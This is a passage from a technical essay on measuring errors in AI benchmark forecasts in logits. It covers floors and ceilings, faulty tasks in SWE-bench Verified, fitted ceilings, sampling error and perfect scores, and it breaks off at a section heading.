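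The survey results are medians across people, which convert in the same way because the forecaster in the middle of the group is the same on both scales. With an even number of forecasts, the median is usually the average of the middle two, so the choice of scale makes a slight difference. If Epoch AI had published only the mean forecast, readers could not have calculated the mean of the forecasters' logits from it.

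Someone who fits a trend in logits but needs a mean score has to make a correction. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) derives one for a logit with any lower and upper limit. With limits of 0 and 1, it simplifies to:

mean score ≈ p + ½σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

Here p is the score that corresponds to the mean logit, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast in logits. If p is 90 percent and σ is 1, the correction is −3.6 points, so the mean score is about 86.4 percent. The correction is zero when p is 50 percent and positive when p is lower.

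A mean is useful for forecasting an average over several benchmarks, because the mean of the average equals the average of the means. Medians don't generally have this property. A forecaster who averages ten medians near 100 percent may overestimate the expected average score, even if each median is right.

### Evidence that logits straighten benchmark scores

Logit errors are easiest to interpret if steady progress really does follow a straight line in logits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes a sigmoid link between a model's capability and its score, which is a straight line in logits:

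logit(score) = α(C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If two benchmarks both follow this formula, C can be eliminated:

logit(score 1) = (α₁/α₂) × logit(score 2) + α₁(D₂ − D₁)

So a plot of one benchmark's logits against the other's should be a straight line, which researchers can check without measuring capability. If the slope isn't 1, α differs between the benchmarks, and one logit on the first represents a different amount of capability from one logit on the second. The SWE-bench and OSWorld forecasts missed by the same number of logits, but they may not have been equally wrong about how capable models would become.

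*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this straight line to look for contamination, where test questions leak into training data. It compared 90 models' logits on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with their logits on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. Models released after the 2025 competition could have been trained on its questions, so the regression allowed their AIME scores to be higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The estimated shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The regression assumed the straight-line relationship, so it does little to test it.

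Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison that comes closer to testing whether scores follow a straight line on the logit scale. On six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of training computation. They fitted a sigmoid and a flexible curve whose logit could bend but never fall. On later models, the average loss was 0.00493 for the sigmoid and 0.00492 for the flexible curve, so letting the logit bend barely reduced the loss. However, the sigmoid's floor and ceiling were free to vary, so this supports a straight line only after adjusting for both.

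Older evidence comes from image recognition. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared models' accuracy on two tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with their accuracy on newly collected versions of both. They fitted straight lines to the raw accuracies, to their logits and to their probits. A probit is a similar transformation that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. The table gives R², the share of variation that each line explains.

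| Scale | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

For CIFAR-10, the fitted line is logit(new) = 0.83 × logit(old) − 0.47. A model that scores 90 percent on the old test should score about 79.5 percent on the new one, and a model that scores 99 percent should score about 96.6 percent. The gap between the tests shrinks from about 10 points to about 2, which a straight line in raw accuracy would not easily match.

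These R² values are limited as evidence because each one measures variation on its own scale. The logit line's R² partly reflects how well it explains differences that the logit has stretched. Two versions of the same test are also likely to have a simpler relationship than, say, a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, avoid both problems. They collected 2,604 scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores in turn, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. They made the predictions on seven scales but converted them back to the original scale before measuring the error. The table shows the median percentage error for one prediction method.

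| Scale used for fitting | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Logit | 7.77% |
| Probit | 7.80% |
| Rank within the benchmark | 8.00% |
| Raw score | 8.25% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 8.84% |
| Square root | 8.95% |
| Logarithm of the score plus 1 | 9.68% |

Using logits reduced the error by only about half a percentage point. With another method, which predicts a model's scores from those of similar models, the error fell even less, from 7.83 to 7.75 percent. The probit did practically as well as the logit, so the results support stretching both ends of the scale, but not the logit in particular. The last three scales in the table stretch only the low end, and all did worse than raw scores.

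### Straighter does not mean predictable

A 2022 forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, tested whether fast improvement on a task predicts further fast improvement. For each task, it compared the gain from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter model with the gain from that model to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The correlation was close to zero across the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and across the subjects in MMLU. Readers suggested using logits instead of percentages, and the author tried this with the Gopher results but still found no correlation.

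This is weak evidence against logits, because most of the scores were in the middle of the scale. On MMLU, the averages were between 25 and 75 percent, and few scores were above 90. Between 25 and 75 percent, one logit is worth 19 to 25 points, so gains rank in much the same order on both scales.

Noise also affects the correlation, because the 7-billion-parameter model's score is both the end of the first gain and the start of the second. If that model scores high on a task by chance, the first gain looks larger and the second looks smaller, so noise alone would make the correlation negative. The author took this as evidence that noise couldn't explain a correlation of zero. But one commenter pointed out that a result near zero may then mean that tasks do have some persistent momentum, just enough to cancel the effect of noise. Another thought that the results for PaLM, a Google model, did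 show a positive correlation, especially in logits.

The exchange doesn't settle how predictable individual tasks are. Changing the scale can straighten a curved trend, but it can't reduce the noise in scores on a 100-question task or show which task will improve next.

### When percentage points are the better unit

Logits can magnify unimportant differences. If a forecast is 0.1 percent and the outcome is 0.5 percent, the logit error is −1.61, much worse than the Cybench miss. For most purposes, both scores mean that the model can't do the tasks. The same thing happens near 100 percent, where the last few wrong answers may come from faulty questions.

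A single case like this can dominate an average. Suppose the survey had included another benchmark with a forecast of 99.9 percent and an outcome of 99. The miss is only 0.9 points, so it would have reduced the mean absolute error from 10.1 points to 8.3. But the same miss is 2.31 logits, so it would have raised the mean absolute error in logits from 0.54 to 0.90 and made up more than half of the total logit error.

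Points are the right unit when costs depend directly on the score. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $20 to fix. If the company expects 99.9 percent of the tasks to succeed and 99 percent do, it pays $180 more than planned. If it expects 60 percent and gets 50 percent, it pays $2,000 more. The second error is about 11 times as large as the first in both dollars and points, but less than a fifth as large in logits.

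Forecasts don't have to be judged on the scale that produces the best forecasts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos fit their method in logits but report a typical error of 4.6 points. They wanted to help people decide whether a benchmark was worth running, which only requires knowing roughly what a model will score.

Measuring error in logits instead of percentage points can change which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster predicts 80 percent, another predicts 97, and the actual score is 90. The second is closer in percentage points (+7 against −10), but the first is closer in logits (−0.81 against +1.28), because 80 percent implies twice as many failures as there were, while 97 percent implies fewer than a third as many.

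Bosse and colleagues found such reversals in real forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe when they scored the logarithms of the counts. Scoring this way penalised forecasting models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak. They recommend reporting scores on both the logarithmic and original scales, and choosing a scale according to what the users of the forecasts care about. For benchmarks, that means measuring errors in percentage points to judge forecasts of how many tasks a model will complete, and in logits to judge forecasts of how fast the odds of success are improving. A tester who chooses the scale after seeing the errors can often choose which forecast scores best.

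## Setting the floor and the ceiling

The logits so far have used 0 and 100 percent as the ends of the scale. When guessing earns some marks or faulty questions make others unattainable, the adjusted logit uses the floor and the ceiling instead:

adjusted logit(y) = ln((y − floor) / (ceiling − y))

This is the ordinary logit of (y − floor)/(ceiling − floor), the share of the usable range that a model has covered. It turns a logistic curve with the same floor and ceiling into a straight line. The error is still the forecast's logit minus the outcome's.

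### How much the ceiling matters

Suppose the forecast is 90 percent, the outcome is 95 percent and the floor is 0. The miss is 5 points for any ceiling, but the logit error depends heavily on the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Room above the forecast | Room above the outcome | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | −0.75 |
| 99 | 9 | 4 | −0.86 |
| 98 | 8 | 3 | −1.03 |
| 97 | 7 | 2 | −1.31 |
| 96 | 6 | 1 | −1.85 |

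The forecast was twice as far below the ceiling as the outcome was if the ceiling is 100, and three and a half times as far if it is 97. The ratio grows because lowering the ceiling takes three points off both gaps, which shrinks the smaller gap by a larger proportion.

If the outcome y is 95 and the ceiling is also 95, ceiling − y is zero and the outcome's logit is infinite. If the ceiling is 94, ceiling − y is negative and has no real logarithm, so the tester can't compute an error. The same happens if the forecast is above the ceiling.

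The ceiling can also change which forecast is closer. Suppose the outcome is 90 and the forecasts are 85 and 93. With a ceiling of 100, the errors are −0.46 and +0.39, so 93 is closer. With a ceiling of 95, the errors are −0.75 and +0.95, so 85 is closer.

The floor has little effect on the error for high scores. Raising the floor from 0 to 25 changes the error from −0.75 to −0.77 for a forecast of 90 and an outcome of 95, but from −0.23 to −0.77 for a forecast of 30 and an outcome of 35.

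### Guessing floors

The usual guessing floor, 1 divided by the number of options, assumes that a test-taker answers correctly when they know the answer and guesses otherwise. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) uses this assumption to convert parents' reports of which words their children know into scores on a four-choice test. If a child knows a share s of the words, then:

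score = s + (1 − s)/4

A child who knows 60 percent of the words should therefore score 70 percent. Solving for s gives (score − 0.25)/0.75, which is the score rescaled to a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 100 percent. The paper also fixes the floor at 25 percent when fitting learning curves to models, and estimates only the ceiling, the midpoint and the slope.

Weak models don't always score the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option tests. Krajewski and colleagues measured the floor on several tests by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. On four-option tests, they got 29.1 percent for ARC-Easy, 21.5 for ARC-Challenge, 30.4 for SciQ and 25.2 for HellaSwag. These tests count the option the model gives the highest probability (usually adjusted for length) as its answer, and even a model that knows nothing may favor right or wrong options.

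When scores are low, changing the floor by a few points can greatly change the error. If the forecast for ARC-Easy is 35 percent and the outcome is 32, the error is +0.40 logits with a floor of 25 and +0.76 with the measured floor of 29.1. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than 5 points above the floor when fitting their main curves, because those scores were noisier. A backtest could apply the same rule to its forecast origins, but dropping low outcomes would hide forecasts that were too high.

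### Bounds for individual questions

A benchmark's questions can have different floors and ceilings. WeirdML V2 asks models to write machine learning code and scores the code by how accurately it classifies data. Some of its questions have a substantial guessing rate, and some can't be solved perfectly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore rescales each raw accuracy, using guessing rates and maximum scores that come with the benchmark:

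rescaled score = max(0, (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing))

If a question has a guessing rate of 20 percent and a maximum of 90, a raw accuracy of 55 becomes 0.5. An accuracy of 20 becomes 0, and so does 15, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. The formula does not cap high values, so a raw accuracy of 97 becomes 1.1.

Epoch AI then fits logistic curves that predict the rescaled scores from each model's ability, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and rescaled scores. It never takes the logit of an observed score, so it can include zeros. A tester who wants to measure error in logits can use the same rescaling but still needs a way to handle zeros.

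Setting ceilings for individual questions also lets us compute a logit error for RE-Bench, the benchmark in the AI Digest survey whose scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI lists theoretical maximums for the benchmark's seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.82, the median forecast of 1.1 has an error of −0.07 logits against the outcome of 1.13. The outcome came from only five of the seven tasks, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, but the error stays between −0.06 and −0.10. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which have no logit. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't considered the maximum.

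### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

For most benchmarks, the ceiling depends on how many questions are faulty, which is harder to establish than a guessing rate. It also depends on the type of fault. If the answer key is wrong on 6 percent of questions, a model that knows the right answers will lose all 6 points, so the ceiling is 94 percent. If those questions instead each have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, the model will probably get about half of them, which puts the ceiling near 97 percent.

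Epoch AI's write-up of the survey puts the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at between 5 and 10 percent, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent if no model can pass a faulty task. It also reports that 87 percent of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run.

The 87 percent is better used as a minimum for the ceiling than as the ceiling itself. A task is solvable if any model has solved it legitimately, but a task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible, and using 87 percent as the ceiling assumes that no later model will solve any of those tasks.

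OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected working code because they required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, so the ceiling would be 83.6 percent if all of them were impossible.

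The best score had passed that level by April 2026, when it reached 93.9 percent. The table compares the possible ceilings with that score and with the survey's forecast for the end of 2025. The forecast was 88 percent, and the actual score was 80.9 percent.

| Basis for the ceiling | Ceiling | Logit error of the survey forecast | Room above 93.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks sound | 100 | +0.55 | 6.1 points |
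| 5 percent faulty | 95 | +0.78 | 1.1 points |
| 10 percent faulty | 90 | +1.60 | None |
| Share ever solved | 87 | Undefined | None |
| OpenAI's audit | 83.6 | Undefined | None |

In April, only the first two ceilings were still above the best score. With a ceiling of 95, the rise from 80.9 to 93.9 is 2.70 logits, about twice the 1.29 logits with a ceiling of 100. A ceiling so close to the best score also makes the measure more sensitive to small changes in the score. One more solved task would add 0.20 logits with a ceiling of 95, compared with 0.04 with a ceiling of 100.

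### Why scores can pass an audited ceiling

A model that scores 93.9 percent fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least about 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found seriously flawed. Contamination probably explains part of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

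SWE-Bench Pro shows the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check found that 27.4 percent of the public tasks were broken, while a separate team of engineers found 34.1 percent. Those figures imply ceilings of about 73 and 66 percent, but the best model had scored 80.3 percent.

Some of the broken tasks raise scores instead of lowering them, because their tests let incomplete work pass. Such lax tests were the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks according to the pipeline, and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. Leaving those tasks out raises the implied ceilings to about 77 and 75, which is still too low. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with the other faults, by remembering the solution, guessing an unstated requirement or succeeding at a task reviewers had judged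 too harshly.

A forecaster predicting published scores needs the highest score models can reach by any means, including memorization. An audit gives an estimate closer to the highest score they could reach from the task description alone. Both ceilings are reasonable for some purposes, but only the first is safe to use in the adjusted logit of a published score.

### Estimating the ceiling from the curve

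Without an audit, a tester can leave the ceiling free and let the fitted curve determine it. Krajewski and colleagues tried this by adding a term to their power law:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α + E

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and A, α and E are constants fitted to the data. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches its ceiling, exp(−E). They fitted the formula to the same twelve benchmarks and again tested it on larger training runs.

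The fitted ceiling was 100 percent for seven benchmarks. The table shows the other five, with average errors on the larger runs in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | Error with the ceiling fixed at 100 | Error with the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 94.7 | 2.58 | 1.70 |
| HellaSwag | 91.2 | 2.98 | 0.79 |
| PIQA | 90.3 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Winogrande | 77.6 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
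| WebQS | 51.0 | 1.66 | 0.28 |

Krajewski and colleagues consider the first three ceilings plausible. They consider the last two unlikely to be correct because the models they fitted were still far from a perfect score on Winogrande and WebQS. Even the larger models scored only about 23 percent on WebQS, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

Yet the WebQS forecasts improved greatly with an implausibly low ceiling. A low ceiling makes the curve bend earlier, which can improve short-range forecasts even if the curve eventually levels off at the wrong score. Good short-range forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a fitted ceiling is correct. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in the fitting procedure, since errors rose or fell by up to 0.8 points on benchmarks where the ceiling stayed at 100.

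The early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about its ceiling. Well before the midpoint, a logistic curve with a floor of 0 is close to an exponential:

score ≈ ceiling × exp(k(t − m))

A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint m gives nearly the same scores. The table shows two made-up curves with the same steepness. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at year 4, and the other has a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint at year 3.5.

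| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 55.5 |

Up to year 2, the curves differ by less than a point, which ordinary noise in benchmark scores would hide. By year 6, they are 33 points apart.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how well a model predicted human preferences as its training data grew. The measure rose by about 0.03 with each doubling of the data, with no sign of levelling off. It must level off eventually because its maximum is 1, but fitting a curve with a free ceiling could not determine at what value.

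### When a fitted ceiling counts

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) built prompts by adding short instructions one at a time, tracked the score on six benchmarks, and fitted curves to estimate the ceiling, the best score this process could reach. They accept a curve's ceiling only if the curve has flattened. All six curves had flattened, with slopes of at most 0.04 percentage points per added instruction over the last fifth of the data. If a curve were still rising, they would report its estimate only as a minimum.

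They also backtested the ceilings by fitting each curve to the first part of its data and counting how often later scores went above the ceiling. They wanted this to happen at most 5 percent of the time, but it happened 27 percent of the time overall and more than half the time on two of the benchmarks. On the AIME mathematics problems, the fit to the full data put the ceiling at 48 percent, even though the score had already reached 63.3 percent.

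Requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far cut the failures to 8 percent. When the method also required at least eight data points and ruled out falling curves, later scores up to eight instructions ahead exceeded the ceiling only 2.4 percent of the time. Spangher and colleagues describe this as a calibration on six curves, not a proof.

This fix doesn't carry over directly to logit errors. On five of the six benchmarks, the new ceiling equaled the best score so far, and a score equal to the ceiling has an infinite logit. A backtest of benchmark scores therefore needs a ceiling somewhat above the best known score.

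### Fitted ceilings that were too low

A curve with a free ceiling often fits past data better because it is more flexible. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared a power law with a levelling-off curve for how many steps ahead small language models learned to reason. The levelling-off curve fitted better in every run, but according to the paper this was nearly guaranteed, because that curve can match the power law almost exactly. Only the size of the improvement was informative. The two curves were hard to tell apart in a run that had reached about 57 percent of its fitted ceiling, and easier to tell apart in runs closer to their ceilings.

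Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, tested both kinds of curve on data not used to fit them. His toy programs search for mathematical rules and add each valid one to a collection. In five runs of 500 rounds, the levelling-off curve fitted the number of rules better than a power law whenever the fit used at least 200 rounds. When Rovai fitted both curves to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law was more accurate in all five runs, with RMSEs of 11 to 130 rules compared with 78 to 504 for the levelling-off curve. He thinks the levelling-off curve predicted the slowdown in growth too early.

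The test is slightly weaker evidence than five defeats out of five suggests, because the levelling-off curve had the better fit in only three of the runs when the test used just 100 rounds. The curve can also forecast well when growth really is slowing. Rovai fitted both curves to 30 months of growth in mathlib4, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and forecast the next 30. The levelling-off curve's error was about a seventh of the power law's. On another library, mathcomp, its error was 67 times as large as the power law's.

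A fitted ceiling also doesn't show whether faulty questions or slower progress is holding scores down. One forum commenter fitted sigmoids with free ceilings to the scores on four leaderboards, and all four curves levelled off below 80 percent. Faulty questions could explain this only if they made up more than a fifth of the total, which the commenter thought was clearly too many. The commenter thought it more likely that slower progress had lowered the fitted ceilings.

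The risk is greatest when the quantity has no known maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid with a free ceiling to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so they argued that growth might soon level off.

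A logistic curve with a floor of 0 reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would have been under two hours in early June 2025, so the sigmoid's ceiling, at twice that horizon, would be under four hours. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

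The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Individual horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12 hours, about three times the ceiling.

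Ge and colleagues cautioned that they had evaluated their curves only on the data used to fit them, that continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. They also fitted a more complex model, in which basic ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid. It stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off, which doesn't match the growth METR reported in November.

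### Fixing the bounds in advance

The bounds, like the choice of forecasting method, must rely only on information available at the forecast origin. A backtest that starts at the end of 2024 can't use OpenAI's 2026 audits or a model's later score of 93.9 percent. Fixing the bounds also leaves fewer parameters to estimate when fitting a sigmoid.

The floor can be the guessing rate, or a measured value if weak models are known to score differently. 100 percent is a sensible default for the ceiling because no score can exceed it. A second, lower ceiling can come from an audit or an estimated error rate, provided it is comfortably above the best score at the forecast origin. A ceiling below the share of questions ever solved is probably too low. A fitted ceiling is worth including only if the curve has already flattened and the implied number of faulty questions is believable.

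The tester should also decide in advance what to do if a forecast or an outcome exceeds a ceiling set below 100. Dropping such cases would bias the results, because outcomes exceed the ceiling when progress goes further than the tester thought possible. It is better to keep the case, report that it exceeded the ceiling, and give its error both in percentage points and as calculated with a ceiling of 100.

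Reporting the errors under two or three ceilings shows how much the conclusions depend on the ceiling. The table does this for the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. To keep the test simple, each column uses one ceiling for all four.

| Benchmark | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 95 | Ceiling 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.60 |
| Cybench | −1.03 | −1.21 | −1.53 |
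| OSWorld | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.74 |
| FrontierMath | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the best under all three ceilings. The Cybench forecast is the worst under ceilings of 100 and 95, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast is slightly worse under a ceiling of 90, because at 88 percent it is only 2 points below the ceiling. A tester could therefore say with some confidence that the FrontierMath forecast was the most accurate, but should call the Cybench forecast the least accurate only if the ceiling for SWE-bench Verified was well above 90.

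## Allowing for sampling error and for scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent

Even with the right floor and ceiling, a score has sampling error, which is chance variation from using a finite number of questions or runs. Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, has only 40 tasks, so a single lucky success adds 2.5 percentage points. As scores approach 0 or 100 percent, sampling error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent need separate treatment because their logits are infinite.

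### The standard error of a logit

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

SE(score) = √(p(1−p)/n)

Dividing by p(1−p), as in the shortcut for small errors, converts this to logits:

SE(logit) ≈ √(p(1−p)/n) × 1/(p(1−p)) = 1/√(n·p·(1−p))

The table applies both formulas to a test of 100 questions. The last column gives the number of questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits.

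| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits | Questions needed for 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, write the same formula in terms of counts. The squared standard error of a logit is 1/e + 1/(n−e), where e is the number of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Near 100 percent, the standard error depends almost entirely on the number of wrong answers. A model with four wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.5 logits whether the test has 100 questions or 1,000.

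For example, a no-change forecast of the GPQA Diamond record would have had an error of −0.56 logits when the record rose from 93.2 to 96.0 percent. With 198 questions, the two scores have standard errors of 0.28 and 0.36 logits. If their sampling errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.28² + 0.36²), or 0.46 logits, so the forecast error would be only 1.2 standard errors. However, both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the difference less noisy. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models question by question, but that requires their results on each question.

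With a floor a and a ceiling c, the slope of the adjusted logit is (c−a)/((y−a)(c−y)), so the tester multiplies SE(score) by that instead.

### Three survey results in standard errors

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and 361 for OSWorld. Dividing each logit error by its standard error shows how easily sampling error could explain the miss.

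| Benchmark | Tasks | Logit error | Standard error | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | −1.03 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | +0.55 | 0.11 | 4.8 |
| OSWorld | 361 | −0.57 | 0.12 | 4.8 |

Cybench has the largest error in logits but the smallest in standard errors, because 40 tasks are too few to measure the error very precisely. The small error in standard errors doesn't make it the best forecast. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured error runs from −1.83 to −0.22 logits, so the forecast odds could have been too low by a factor of anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.

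The same uncertainty affects the ranking of the three forecasts. The Cybench error is 0.46 logits larger than the OSWorld error, but the standard error of that difference is 0.43. The Cybench forecast probably had the largest error in logits, but the evidence is weak.

A lower ceiling changes these ratios less than it changes the logit errors. With a ceiling of 95 percent for SWE-bench Verified, the logit error rises from 0.55 to 0.78, but the standard error also rises, from 0.11 to 0.15. The miss therefore grows from 4.8 to 5.4 standard errors.

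### Fixed questions and repeated runs

Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, because most people use a benchmark to learn about a skill. A forecaster who predicts the published score is predicting performance on one particular list of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of noise:

total variance = variance from sampling questions + variance from run to run

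The second term accounts for variation in a model's answers to the same question. Wang says this run-to-run noise is the only noise that counts if we care only about a specific list of questions. For a single run marked right or wrong, the total variance per question is p(1−p), so the formula above is an upper limit on the noise for a fixed list.

Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Run-to-run noise then makes up two thirds of the total variance, so two runs per question cut the total by a third, six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating six runs of 100 questions as 600 independent questions would therefore make the standard error too small, unless the tester cares only about those 100 questions.

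The Cybench outcome of 82 percent is an average success rate for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the model's system card, which refers to 30 trials, Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks. If the score averages 30 attempts at each task, its run-to-run standard error is at most 1/√(39 × 30 × 0.82 × 0.18), or 0.08 logits. In that case, the median forecast missed the score on those tasks by at least 13 standard errors. The miss was only about 2.5 standard errors when judged as a forecast of performance on the wider pool of similar tasks.

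A model's average score over several attempts is also different from the share of tasks it solves at least once. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of 37 Cybench tasks when one success in 10 attempts was enough. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Sonnet 4.5's average score for single attempts was 60 percent. A forecast of one measure shouldn't be scored against the other.

### Related questions, record scores and grading errors

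The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but questions about the same passage of text, or tasks from the same software project, tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test, about three times as large.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this clustering in 129 public submissions and found that differences between repositories typically accounted for 3.4 percent of the variance in outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by:

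√(1 + (m−1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between repositories. If the tasks were spread evenly, m would be about 42 and the standard error would grow by a factor of 1.54, so the survey's SWE-bench miss would fall from 4.8 to 3.1 standard errors. An uneven spread would lower that number further. This correction, like the sampling of questions, matters only when generalising beyond the tasks on the list.

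Akhtar and colleagues make a much larger adjustment in their saturation index. They replace n with its square root, which treats 500 tasks as about 22, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the index. This adjustment isn't an estimate of sampling error, and using it as one in a backtest would mean attributing almost any forecast miss to sampling error.

Sampling error also tends to inflate the frontier score, because that score is the highest of several. If two equally able models had independent sampling errors, the higher score would on average be 0.56 standard errors too high, or about 3.4 points on Cybench.

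Standard errors don't cover grading mistakes, which can have a larger effect. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says earlier grading had marked some successful Cybench submissions as wrong. It reran the comparison on 35 tasks, and *Section 3*, a web summary of the card, gives Opus 4.5's new score as 89 percent. Using 89 percent instead of 82 as the outcome would change the survey's error from −1.03 to −1.60 logits, a bigger shift than the standard error of 0.41. Part of the change in score may come from using fewer tasks.

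### Small tests and perfect scores

On short tests, the usual 95 percent interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. At a score of 0 or 100 percent, the interval has no width, because p(1−p) is zero and so is the standard error. A model that gets three questions out of three right would seem to have a true accuracy of exactly 100 percent.

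Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 82 percent on 40 tasks, the interval runs from about 67 to 91 percent, so the survey forecast of 62 percent still falls outside it. The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers.

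For 40 right answers out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91.2 to 100 percent, and the Bayesian interval from 91.4 to 99.94 percent. In logits, the Bayesian interval runs from 2.4 to 7.4. A perfect score on a short test therefore gives an estimate that is fairly precise in percentage points but very imprecise in logits.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 10 trials on each of the 35 Cybench tasks in Anthropic's test. Its odds of success were 350 to 0, and dividing by zero makes the logit infinite. Any forecast below 100 percent therefore has a logit error of minus infinity, so a forecast of 99.9 percent scores no better than a forecast of 5 percent.

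### Repairing the logit

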